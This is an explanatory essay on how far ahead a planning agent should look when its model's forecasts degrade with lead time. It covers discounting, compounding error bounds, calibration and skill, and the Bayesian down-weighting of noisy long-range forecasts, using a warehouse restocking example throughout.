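# How far ahead an agent should plan when its forecasts are imperfect

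## Planning with a model, and how far ahead forecasts can be trusted

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, planning means choosing an action by predicting its likely results. To do this, an agent needs a model, which is a rule for predicting how its surroundings will respond. Designers usually estimate the model from data, so it is never quite right, and its predictions tend to get worse the further ahead they run. But many important results arrive late, so the designer has to decide how far ahead the agent should look, and whether looking far ahead with a poor model is better or worse than looking a short way ahead.

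This problem appears in several fields under different names. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, researchers face it when choosing a discount factor or a simulation length. Control engineers and operations researchers face it when deciding how often to revise a schedule. Since the 1960s, meteorologists have been measuring how long a forecast stays useful.

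### A warehouse that orders ahead

A warehouse that sells one product might use a program to decide every morning how many units to order from the supplier. *DeepStock* (2026) describes such a program that, as of October 2025, handled restocking for every product Alibaba sold on its consumer platform.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary for such a problem. The program, called the agent, observes a state and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. In the warehouse, the state is mainly the stock on the shelves plus the orders already on their way, the action is the quantity to order, and the reward is the day's profit. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Alibaba's policy uses a neural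 network to set a target for total stock. The policy then orders the target minus everything on hand or inbound, or nothing if stock already meets the target.

A planning agent also has a world model, a learned or estimated rule for predicting the next state and reward from the current state and action. For a warehouse, nearly all the difficulty is in predicting demand, and the rest is bookkeeping. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (2018) takes this approach for a perishable product, using probabilistic demand forecasts as the model.

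In an invented example, the warehouse opens with 50 units, the model predicts sales of 20 a day, and an order placed this morning arrives on the evening of the second day. Each sale earns $3, and each unit left overnight costs 10 cents. If the agent tries out an order of 30 units in the model, the closing stocks for the first three days are 30, 40 and 20, and the profits are $57, $56 and $58. If it tries ordering nothing, the closing stocks are 30, 10 and 0, and the profits are $57, $59 and $30, with the drop on the third day because stock runs out. Each of these simulated sequences is called a rollout, in which the model's prediction for one day becomes the starting point for the next.

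An agent that adds up three days of profit will order the 30 units, because it expects $171 if it orders and $146 if it doesn't. An agent that adds up only two days will order nothing, because it expects $113 if it orders and $116 if it doesn't. Within two days, the delivery adds storage costs but no sales. So a horizon can be too short even when the model is perfect.

The agent can stop early without making this mistake if it learns a value estimate, which is a guess of the total reward still to come from a given state, and adds it at the point where the simulation ends. Forty units on the shelf on the second evening are worth more in later profit than ten, and a decent value estimate will reflect that. Truncation means ending a rollout at a chosen point and using a value estimate for the rest.

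Now suppose the model is wrong and customers actually buy 15 units a day. The simulated stock is 5 units too low after one day and 15 too low after three. This growth of prediction error along a rollout is called compounding error. It happens because each prediction starts from the previous one, which is already wrong. In many systems the error grows much faster than it does here.

### Discounting, and what "horizon" can mean

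The usual way to make an agent give less weight to distant rewards is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ, so a reward k steps away has weight γ^k. A reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its weight when γ = 0.9 and 90% when γ = 0.99.

The weights of all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that the agent considers, which is about 10 for γ = 0.9 and about 100 for γ = 0.99. Gazi and colleagues interpret it as the average number of steps in a process that continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise ends. Steps beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ = 0.9 and a constant reward, about a third of the total weight lies beyond the tenth step.

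Changing γ can change what the agent does. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with small environments in which the agent comes to a fork. In one, the best choice is the left branch for γ below 0.5 and the right branch above it. In another, it is left for very small γ, right for intermediate values and left again for very large ones, which happens when one branch gives a small reward immediately and a large one much later. Lengthening the horizon can therefore move the agent away from a branch and then back to it, rather than steadily towards a "more patient" option.

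So far the discount factor has represented both the evaluation horizon and the planning horizon. The evaluation horizon is how far into the future results count when someone judges the agent's behaviour. For example, the warehouse's owner may judge the program on a full year's profit. This horizon is part of the problem. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) treats it that way, listing a fixed number of stages, a discounted infinite future and the average reward per stage as alternative criteria of success. The planning horizon is how far into the future the agent lets results influence its present choice, and the designer or the agent can set it freely.

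In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) distinguish the horizon an agent plans over from the horizon used to evaluate its policy. They point out that with an exact model, the only reason to plan over less than the evaluation horizon is to save computation. But when the agent has estimated its model from data, a shorter planning horizon can produce a better policy, even as measured over the full evaluation horizon.

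Lookahead depth is a separate quantity, the number of future steps the agent simulates or searches before it chooses. Planners that search a tree of possible futures often set the depth to 1/(1−γ), as Jiang and colleagues note, which makes it equal to the planning horizon. The two differ when the agent adds a value estimate to its search. For example, an agent that simulates three days and then adds a value estimate learned with γ = 0.99 has a lookahead depth of 3 and a planning horizon of about 100.

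An agent does not have to carry out everything it has planned. The warehouse program might simulate two weeks of orders, place only today's, and plan again tomorrow using today's sales. Its commitment length, the number of planned actions it carries out before it observes and plans again, is then one day. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, gives an example in which the operator plans 36 periods and fixes the first 24. The paper also uses "forecast horizon" in a sense common in operations research, to mean a plan long enough that nothing after its end could change the best decisions now, so any longer plan also qualifies. This definition takes the forecast inside the plan as given, so it does not account for the error that extra length might add.

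METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, but this measures task length, not how far ahead a model plans. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which METR expects a model to succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time.

### Accuracy, calibration and skill

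A forecast can be good because it is accurate or because it is well calibrated, and whether an agent should trust it depends on which. An accurate forecast is close to what happens. For probabilities, the common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Forecasts are well calibrated when the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

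Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, show that two calibrated forecasters can differ widely in accuracy. In their example, it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, while a colleague says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, since it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a "refinement" score, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. The colleague's whole 0.25 is refinement. Foster and Hart also recall an older theorem by which a forecaster with no meteorological knowledge can guarantee calibration whatever the weather does, so calibration alone does not show skill at predicting the weather.

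The 50% forecaster is stating the base rate, the long-run frequency of the event. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that the base rate is always a reliable forecast but not a very informative one. For the warehouse, the forecast every morning would be a 30% chance of demand above 25 units, because demand is that high on 30% of days. That is enough to choose a sensible standing order, but it gives no reason to order more for Thursday than for Tuesday.

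We therefore need a third notion, skill, which is accuracy compared with the base rate. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a machine-learning system for weather forecasting, uses the standard formula, one minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the base rate's. A perfect forecast gets 1 and the base rate gets 0. Skill does not guarantee calibration either. Foster and Hart mention a forecaster who says 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. The Brier score is 1/16, which makes the skill 0.75, yet the probabilities are badly off, and a planner that took them at face value would hedge unnecessarily. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp (concentrated) as possible, subject to calibration.

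*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested whether calibration matters to an agent that orders stock for a simulated store selling a perishable product, replanning as it goes. With a calibrated demand model, the out-of-stock ratio was 2.8%, compared with 5.4% for the uncalibrated one, but waste was higher, at 2.2% compared with 1.0%. Which agent did better therefore depends on what a lost sale costs relative to a spoiled item. The result does show that a forecast's stated probabilities, and not only its central estimate, change what a planner does.

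### How far forecasts reach

Forecast skill usually falls as lead time grows, and it eventually reaches zero. An agent's forecast reach is the longest lead time at which its forecasts are still calibrated and beat a base-rate forecast.

The closest published analogue comes from meteorology. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) measured how far ahead forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts outperform the climatological distribution, which is the normal spread of weather for the place and season. They corrected the forecasts for known bias and counted them as skilful only while the advantage was statistically significant. The limit was 16 to 23 days for local weather at a given moment, and considerably longer for averages over larger areas or longer periods.

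How far ahead an agent's forecasts can be trusted depends on the quantity it predicts, and forecasts of coarse quantities can usually be trusted further ahead. A warehouse manager may have no idea how many units will sell on a particular Thursday two months from now but still have a fair idea of that month's total.

How far ahead a forecast is useful also depends on whether it is a single simulation or an ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different conditions. Buizza and Leutbecher, who worked with ensembles, explain why a single simulation does worse near the limit. Far enough ahead, the simulated state and the real one are like two independent draws from the same climate. Each has variance σ², so their squared difference averages 2σ², while predicting the climatological mean gives a mean squared error of σ². A single long rollout can therefore have twice the mean squared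 error of using no forecast, while an ensemble with the right spread still carries some information.

Better processing of a model's output can also make its forecasts useful further ahead. In *Radar Maxima* (2025), a study of heavy-rain forecasts, the raw model had little skill beyond 12 hours. Statistically calibrated forecasts of the heaviest rain anywhere in an area were still skillful at 21 hours, the furthest ahead they ran. It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from the easier task of forecasting for a whole area.

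### Three candidate answers

Some of the future that matters to an agent's evaluation lies beyond the reach of its forecasts, and there are three candidate answers to what the agent should do about it.

1. Plan no further than the forecasts reach.
2. Plan as far as results matter, but represent uncertainty correctly.
3. Shorten the plan only where the model is unsure.

Ignoring everything beyond the forecast reach can be disastrous, even though it keeps noise out of the comparison between plans. Suppose a supplier needs ten days to deliver, and demand forecasts beat the base rate for only seven. An order placed today can't earn anything within seven days, so an agent that ignored everything later would never have a reason to order. Yet it knows average sales, which is enough information to avoid an empty warehouse. Adding a value estimate at day seven would also solve the problem, if the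 estimate is good.

The case for planning over the full horizon is that a model with correct uncertainty needs no cut-off. Beyond the point where it can forecast demand, it predicts the base rate whatever the agent orders, so plans differ only in the effects of the agent's own actions, such as the stock on the shelf. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) gives a proof that supports this view. Suppose the agent's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that within every group of events with the same payoff, they add up to the number of events that occur. Then the policy with the higher expected total payoff also delivers the higher total. The proof is little more than arithmetic, and approximate calibration gives approximately correct predictions of the total. But the probabilities have to be calibrated for both policies being compared, including the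 one the agent never carries out, and this can't be checked for a ten-step plan that nobody has tried because there is no record of its results.

An agent can try to shorten its plans only where its model is unsure, so that it can still plan far ahead elsewhere. A warehouse may have ten years of records for table salt and two weeks for a new snack, and there is no obvious reason to plan both over the same number of days. This approach requires a measure of model uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from too little data rather than from chance. Designers often train several models and measure how much they disagree. They can end the rollout where the disagreement gets large, or subtract an uncertainty penalty, proportional to the doubt, from the predicted reward. Both methods depend on the models disagreeing when they are wrong. If a competitor opens across the street and nothing like it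 has happened in the ten years of records, the models may all make the same wrong forecast for salt.

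## How prediction error grows with each step ahead

How far ahead an agent can usefully forecast depends mainly on how much error its model adds at each step and how much the system magnifies the error already there. Stock in the warehouse is a running total, so a simulation that is 5 units too low on Monday evening is still 5 units too low on Tuesday, plus whatever error Tuesday adds. Forecasting is harder for a robot balancing a pole, because a simulated pole that leans slightly further than the real one also falls faster, and the gap widens even if the model adds no new error. A room with a thermostat is easier to forecast than either, because it keeps returning to the same temperature and old errors fade.

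### The error recursion

Suppose a simulation and the real system start from the same state and receive the same actions. Let e_k be the distance between the simulated state and the real one after k steps. Two assumptions are enough to limit how fast it grows. Starting from a real state, the model's prediction for the next step is never off by more than ε. And if we feed the model two states that are a distance d apart, its predictions are at most L·d apart. The error after the next step then consists of the old error, magnified at most L times, and the new error:

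e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + ε

Starting from zero, the limit is ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two and ε(1 + L + L²) after three. After H steps it is

e_H ≤ ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1), or εH when L = 1.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) gives the same bound as a reason for robots to use models that predict several steps at once. The table below gives the bound for ε = 0.01 and the number of steps the agent can simulate before the error might exceed 0.5.

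| Growth factor L | Largest error after 10 steps | Largest error after 50 steps | Steps with error at most 0.5 | The same with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 50 | 500 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 18 | 41 |

After ten steps the three systems' errors still look similar, but after fifty they differ by a factor of more than a hundred. A designer who tests a model only over short rollouts could easily miss this difference.

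The last two columns come from solving the bound for H. An agent that can tolerate an error of τ can simulate τ/ε steps when L = 1, and ln(1 + τ(L − 1)/ε)/ln L steps when L is greater than 1. When L is less than 1, the error never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here, so an agent that can tolerate that much error can simulate any number of steps.

The benefit of a tenfold reduction in the model's one-step error therefore depends on L. At L = 1, the model can predict ten times as far. At L = 1.1, each tenfold reduction adds about 24 steps, since ln 10/ln 1.1 ≈ 24. Keeping the error below 0.5 for 500 steps at L = 1.1 would require a one-step error of about 10^−22. No realistic amount of data will achieve that, so the designer of such a system has to replan often or predict something coarser.

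The bound is a worst case, in which every new error is in the same direction. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error at L = 1 grows with the square root of H, so after fifty steps at ε = 0.01 it is about 0.07 instead of 0.5. A model that overestimates demand by 5 units every day therefore accumulates far more error over a long rollout than one that is 5 units too high on some days and 5 too low on others.

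The growth factor also depends on what the agent does. In the warehouse example, the model predicted sales of 20 a day when customers bought 15, so with a fixed order plan the stock error grows by 5 units a day without end. If the agent instead simulates a policy that always orders up to the same total, the simulated agent orders 5 units more when simulated stock is 5 units too low. With a two-day delivery time, the error then settles at 10 units. So a simulation of a policy that reacts to what happens can stay accurate for much longer than a simulation of a fixed list of actions.

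### When outcomes are random

In a random world, we can measure a model's error by ε, the largest gap between the probability it gives any event at the next step and the true probability. Distance between states is a poor measure here, because even a perfect model will simulate different daily sales from the ones that occur. Given ε, we can draw the simulated and real next states jointly so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. If they match, the following step starts from the same state in both, and the argument repeats. The probability that the rollout departs from reality at some point in H steps is therefore at most Hε. For ε = 0.01 and fifty steps, this bound is 0.5, and the tighter bound, 1 − 0.99^50, is about 0.39.

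From this we can work out how wrong the agent's estimate of a policy's value can be. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and M. A rollout that departs from reality at step t can misjudge all the reward from then on, which is worth at most γ^t·M/(1−γ). The chance of departing at any particular step is at most ε. Adding up over all steps gives a value error of at most

εγM/(1−γ)²

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) adapts an earlier result to obtain a bound of this form for rollouts of any depth. The bound has one factor of 1/(1−γ) because a longer horizon has more steps at which the rollout can go wrong, and a second because more reward depends on each step.

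With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the value error is at most 0.9M, when the largest possible value is 10M. With γ = 0.99, it is at most 99M out of a possible 100M, so the bound no longer rules out an estimate that is completely wrong. As a share of the largest possible value, this bound is roughly ε times the effective horizon. This suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a model that is wrong 1% of the time at each step deserves little trust over an effective horizon of 100 steps.

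The rule is pessimistic because the calculation treats every departure from reality as a total loss. If a simulated warehouse sells 21 units on a day when the real one sells 20, the simulation has departed from reality, but the difference hardly affects profit.

### Why a model drifts away from its training data

In the recursion, ε measures the model's error when it starts from a real state, and designers usually minimise it in training. L measures how the model responds to a slightly wrong state. Training on real data may do very little to control L, so a model can have a tiny ε and a very large L.

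Talvitie shows how badly this can turn out in Shooter, a simple video game. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets. Each shot loses the player 1 point and each hit earns 10, with another 10 for hitting a bullseye that slides back and forth across the target. The model predicts each pixel of the next image from the current image alone. When a bullseye is in the middle of its target, a single image doesn't show which way it is moving, so the model can't reliably predict its next position. The model can predict everything else perfectly, so it seems that this flaw should only lose the agent some bullseye bonuses.

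The model is nearly useless for planning, even though it has the lowest one-step error possible for a model of its type. Its wrong guess produces an image that the real game never shows and that is unlike anything in the training data. Each prediction from there is worse than the last, and after a few steps the simulated targets tend to disappear. Talvitie describes a second model of the same type that makes the same mistakes on real images, so a test of one-step accuracy can't distinguish the two. But the second model gives sensible predictions from corrupted images, so an agent can plan with it.

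One remedy is to run the model alongside the real game and train the model to predict the game's next image from the model's simulated one, so that it learns to correct its own mistakes. Talvitie proves that in a deterministic world, for rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state, the error measured this way gives a tighter bound on the value error than ordinary one-step error does.

The remedy can penalise a correct model when the world is random. Suppose a coin is flipped once and then stays as it fell. If the real coin lands heads and the simulated coin lands tails, a perfect model will correctly predict that the simulated coin stays tails, but the training procedure will penalise it for not predicting heads.

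Researchers still have not solved this problem. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reviews the main remedies, including predicting a compressed description of the scene instead of its pixels, keeping rollouts short, and returning regularly to real observations. It concludes that they help but none eliminates compounding error, which is worst where objects touch and collide because a small timing error there can change everything that follows.

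### Error growth in experiments

According to the recursion, error growth depends more on the system than on the model. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022), Lambert, Pister and Calandra tested this on a simple simulated system with three state variables and adjustable stability, which corresponds to L in the long run. At each stability setting, they trained neural networks on 100 recorded sequences and measured the error at each step of rollouts on 100 new ones.

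The results fit the theory well. In stable systems the error soon reached a steady level. As the dial approached 1 the errors got much worse, and above 1 they grew so fast that the researchers could not sensibly compute or plot them. More random noise raised the error but didn't make it compound faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 also didn't make it compound faster, provided the researchers held the strength of the interactions between variables constant. Changing the size or design of the network made little difference in the simple system. In simulated robots it sometimes mattered a lot, but the best design for one robot was not the best for another.

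Lambert and colleagues also found that in many of their simulated tasks the error eventually stopped growing, but usually after the predictions had already become useless for control. They included a "model" that predicts zero for every variable at every step, and in the simple system its errors were comparable to the neural network's. If a forecast ignores the current state and the action, its error doesn't grow at all, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions. A flat error curve is therefore encouraging for long-range planning only if it lies well below the error of a base-rate forecast.

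In tests on recordings from a real 27-gram drone, a model trained on fewer readings per second predicted more accurately, even though each of its steps covered more time. Designers can thus extend a forecast by choosing longer steps, so that each second of flight needs fewer predictions. But the agent then can't plan anything that happens between steps.

### When long horizons need little extra data

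*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the amount of data an agent needs to find a good policy barely grows with the number of steps H in an episode. This and related theoretical results seem to contradict the analysis above, whose bounds suggest steep growth.

In the version for recorded data, the agent has K past episodes and N candidate models. It keeps every model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, then picks the policy whose value is highest under the least favourable model it has kept. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of this policy falls short of a good comparison policy's by at most a constant times

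√(C·V·log(N/δ)/K) + C·log(N/δ)/K

Here V is the variance of the comparison policy's total reward, and C measures how poorly the data cover the situations this policy gets into. H does not appear. For an agent that collects its own data as it goes, H appears only inside logarithms, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 makes little difference.

The proof depends on two facts. If the same rule governs every step, an episode of 500 steps contains 500 observations of that rule, so longer episodes give the agent more to learn from. And if the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4 however long the episode lasts, which limits the combined effect of chance across all the steps. Wang and colleagues weight the model's error at each step by how much the future reward varies there, and the sum of these weighted errors does not grow with H. The usual proof assumes that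 the whole reward is at stake at every step and adds up H worst cases, so its total does grow with H.

The two kinds of result are consistent because the recursion treats ε as fixed, while Wang and colleagues let it shrink as data accumulate. It can shrink towards zero because they assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right. In Shooter no model of the permitted type is right, so the error remains however long the agent plays. Wang and colleagues also cap the total reward, so a longer episode doesn't put more reward at risk. This removes one of the two factors of 1/(1−γ) in the value bound.

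The data requirement can still be very large for other reasons. If the recorded agent reached every combination of state and action with a probability of at least 0.1% at every step, then with enough episodes C is at most 2,000. If it never tried the actions that a good policy needs, C has no limit. The method also requires a search over all policies and all surviving models, which can rarely be done exactly. The guarantee covers how good the chosen policy is, but not predictions of the system's state at step 500. For example, an agent may be unable to predict which products will be out of stock next June and still know which ordering rule earns more over the year.

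So a long horizon does little harm only when the model can become exactly right. Most models of warehouses, robots and economies leave out something that matters, so more data can reduce their error only so far. I would therefore treat compounding error as the normal case, and the horizon-free results as a reason to try a better type of model before shortening the horizon.

### Calibration at longer lead times

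Error growth matters less if the model's stated uncertainty grows with it. A planner can cope with a vague forecast for next month as long as the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so the next thing to check is whether forecasts stay calibrated as lead time grows.

Adler, Chang and colleagues checked this in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) for five time-series foundation models. These are large networks trained on many kinds of numerical records so that they can forecast a new series without further training. The test data included hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose readings, crime reports and monthly patent numbers. The researchers compared stated probabilities with observed frequencies at nine levels, from 10% to 90%, and treated an average gap under 5 percentage points as good.

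Accuracy and calibration both got worse further ahead, but calibration often remained good. For reviews, the models were as well calibrated at 64 steps as at the start. For shop sales and crime, the calibration gap was still about 5 points or less at 64 days. Patents were the exception, with average gaps of 15 to 26 points. Two older methods, ARIMA and N-BEATS, were generally worse calibrated than the foundation models.

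The shop result is encouraging for a warehouse that has to order two months ahead, but a calibrated forecast can still be inaccurate. On the glucose data, the models were well calibrated even though their typical error was about six times that of a rule that repeats the last reading. The comparison unfairly favors the rule, because it receives each reading just before predicting the next one.

Calibration was much worse when the models forecast 256 steps by feeding their own forecasts back in, and all the models that did this were overconfident. A model that takes its own median forecast as input treats it as an observation, so its uncertainty starts again from almost nothing. Simulating 100 random futures and feeding each one back separately worked better than feeding back a few fixed quantiles. Forecasting 64 or 128 steps at a time also worked better than forecasting 16, because the model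 reused its own output less often. These results suggest that much of the overconfidence came from the feedback and not only from how far ahead the models were forecasting.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a language model to forecast events from the same evidence. In the standard method, the model reads all the evidence at once and states a probability. In the paper's method, the model judges each piece of evidence separately, and a fixed formula combines those judgments with a base rate. The paper grouped the questions by whether the answer came 7, 30 or 60 days later.

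The advantage of Chen and colleagues' method over the ordinary one grew with lead time, from 6.8 to 11.9 points on a composite score. The difference in overconfidence grew from 13.3 to 23.3 points. These figures are differences between the methods and don't show how well either one did at each lead time. But overconfidence on this measure can't be negative, so the ordinary method must have been overconfident by at least 23 points at 60 days. Chen and colleagues explain that it kept giving one answer a high probability as the evidence got weaker, while their method spread its probabilities more widely. Overconfidence at long range therefore seems to depend partly on how an agent turns evidence into a probability, which a designer can change without a better model.

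Other evidence suggests that language models keep some skill for weeks. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, tested models on 1,499 questions about politics, business and world events that resolved by the end of 2025. The models worked from web research that AI agents had done in late October. About 29% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always predicted that rate would have had a Brier score of 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.179, for skill of 0.35 and 0.13. The scores combine questions that resolved up to ten weeks after the research, so skill at ten weeks alone may be lower.

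All the models in that study gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, which was too high. Bosse and colleagues noticed that plans announced by large institutions almost never happened within three months. An agent with this bias would expect other people's projects, and perhaps its own, to finish sooner than they do.

Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer a way to compare language models with human forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) plots the Brier scores of language models and of market prices against the time left before each event was decided. Both generally improved as the event came closer. Some models did better than the market at longer lead times, but the market was more accurate in the last few hours because prices reflected breaking news faster. Early prices may understate how well people can forecast, since a market with few traders can be slow to correct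 a mistake.

### Measuring an agent's forecast reach

A designer can measure forecast reach from an agent's own records. The designer first chooses the quantities that the agent's decisions depend on, such as total demand over the delivery period. The designer then starts rollouts from many past states, gives the model the actions the agent took, and stores the predicted probabilities for several lead times, say 1, 7, 30 and 60 days.

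Forecasts at each lead time need to be compared with the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, explains why a low Brier score is not enough. If an event happens 5% of the time, a forecaster who always answers 5% scores 0.0475, which looks excellent even though the forecasts contain no information about any particular case.

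Bosse and colleagues write the Brier score as the calibration error, minus a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, plus the base rate's score. A forecast therefore beats the base rate exactly when its credit is larger than its calibration error. Gemini 3 Pro had a credit of 0.085 and a calibration error of 0.013, so it beat the base rate. As lead time grows, the credit usually shrinks towards zero. The agent's reach ends when the credit no longer exceeds the calibration error, or earlier if the calibration error passes the designer's limit.

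If the credit is still substantial at that point, recalibrating the probabilities may make the forecasts useful further ahead. If it is close to zero, the forecasts can't distinguish one case from another, and recalibration won't help.

The predictability horizon can be sensitive to the exact threshold used to define it. *Stochastic thermodynamics and predictability of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2026) compares two models of the Madden-Julian Oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical weather. It defines the horizon as the first lead time at which a correlation measure of skill falls below 0.6. For the first three weeks, the simpler model achieved 70 to 80% of the other's correlation, but its horizon was about 20 days, compared with about 40 for the other. When skill declines slowly, a modest difference in skill changes the horizon a lot, so it is better to report skill at every lead time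 than the horizon alone.

The main practical difficulty is getting enough data. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and we want to show that a forecast of 70% is better than one of 60%. The expected difference in Brier score is only 0.01, while the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.09. We need roughly 340 independent questions at each lead time for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. A warehouse gets only six separate 60-day periods in a year for each product. It can pool hundreds of products, but a holiday or a recession affects many of them at once, so they provide fewer independent cases than there are products.

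The records also cover only the actions the agent took, so the designer can't use them to check how well the model forecasts under an untried policy, such as doubling every order. The designer can check this by trying the policy on a few products for a while and scoring those forecasts separately, but will lose some profit if the policy turns out to be worse.

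## Why noisy long-range forecasts deserve less weight

A designer who knows how quickly an agent's forecasts get worse with lead time can have the agent use every forecast as it stands, ignore those beyond a certain day, or use them all but trust the distant ones less. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain, favours the last option and gives a formula for how much less to trust them.

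### A patient agent that appears to discount

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) studies an agent that cares about next year exactly as much as about today. The agent has to choose between rewards at different delays without knowing how large they will be. It mentally simulates each reward, which gives the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Before it simulates anything, it also has a prior, a belief about how large such rewards usually are.

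Suppose the prior has mean μ and variance σ_u², and the simulation error for a reward k steps away has variance σ_k². If both are normally distributed and the simulated value is s, the agent's best estimate of the reward is

μ + D(k)·(s − μ), where D(k) = 1/(1 + σ_k²/σ_u²)

The agent starts from the usual value and moves a fraction D(k) of the way towards the simulated value. The fraction is close to 1 when the noise is small compared with the ordinary variation between rewards, and close to 0 when the noise is much larger.

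If each simulated step adds an independent error with the same variance, the total noise variance grows in proportion to the delay. The weight on a forecast k steps ahead is then D(k) = 1/(1 + αk), where α is the noise variance per step divided by the prior variance. With α = 0.1, the weight is 0.5 at ten steps and 0.1 at ninety. If the prior mean is zero, the agent values a reward of 100 at an average of 50 when it is ten steps away and 10 when it is ninety steps away. The agent therefore appears impatient, even though it doesn't discount future rewards. Gabaix and Laibson prove that fitting a standard discounting model to its choices would recover D(k) as its discount function.

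Noisy forecasts may explain some of the impatience we see in people and animals. In one experiment, monkeys facing an abstract choice on a computer discounted later rewards by about 10% per second, but the same monkeys barely discounted in a foraging task with the same timing. If this explanation is right, better forecasters should also discount less. The right weight for long-range forecasts therefore depends on the model and the task, and a designer should adjust it whenever the model improves.

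### How this differs from a discount factor

The weight 1/(1 + αk) falls much more slowly at long delays than a constant discount factor does. A discount factor of 0.933 also gives a weight of 0.5 at ten steps, but at ninety steps it gives 0.002 instead of 0.1. Gabaix and Laibson show that their agent behaves as if it had a constant discount factor only if the noise variance grows exponentially, which they consider implausible. Exponential growth is more plausible for the unstable systems in the previous section. If each step multiplies the typical error by L, it multiplies the variance by L². Once the noise is large, the weight therefore falls by a factor of L² per step. For L = 1.1, that is like a discount factor of 0.83. So a constant discount factor may suit distant forecasts for a robot balancing a pole, but it is a poor fit for a running total like warehouse stock.

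A discount factor also shrinks every reward towards zero, while the Bayesian agent shrinks its estimate towards the prior mean. Suppose the warehouse usually sells 20 units a day, and the model predicts 24 for a day when the forecast should get a weight of 0.5. The best estimate is then 22. An agent that discounts by half counts the 24 sales as 12, so it undervalues both the ordinary demand it knows well and the extra 4 units it is unsure of. If it has to pay for stock today, it may order too little. Shrinking towards the prior mean can even make a reward look better with delay. With a prior mean of 1, a reward of 0.5 looks like 0.75 on average when the weight is 0.5.

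A designer can estimate these weights without knowing either variance. For each lead time k, the designer takes the simulated and actual values from the agent's records and fits a straight line that predicts the actual value from the simulated one. The slope of that line estimates D(k).

### The optimizer's curse

Noise is more of a problem because a planner compares many forecasts and acts on the most favorable one. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if an agent estimates the value of several plans without bias and chooses the one with the highest estimate, that plan will on average turn out worse than estimated.

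Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The plan the agent chooses has an estimated value at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and a true value no higher. The agent's error on the chosen plan, meaning the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large as its error on the best plan. The error on the best plan averages zero, so the error on the chosen plan averages zero or more.

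If the plans are all equally good and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the agent overestimates the best-looking plan by an average of 0.56σ when there are two plans, 0.85σ when there are three, and 1.54σ when there are ten. The curse is weaker when some plans really are better. With three plans worth −σ, 0 and σ, the average overestimate is 0.54σ, and the agent picks the best plan 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22σ for this case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. Errors that affect every plan equally don't change the agent's choice. If the warehouse program has the wrong figure for next month's rent, its ranking of possible orders stays the same.

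Auction bidders face a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01.

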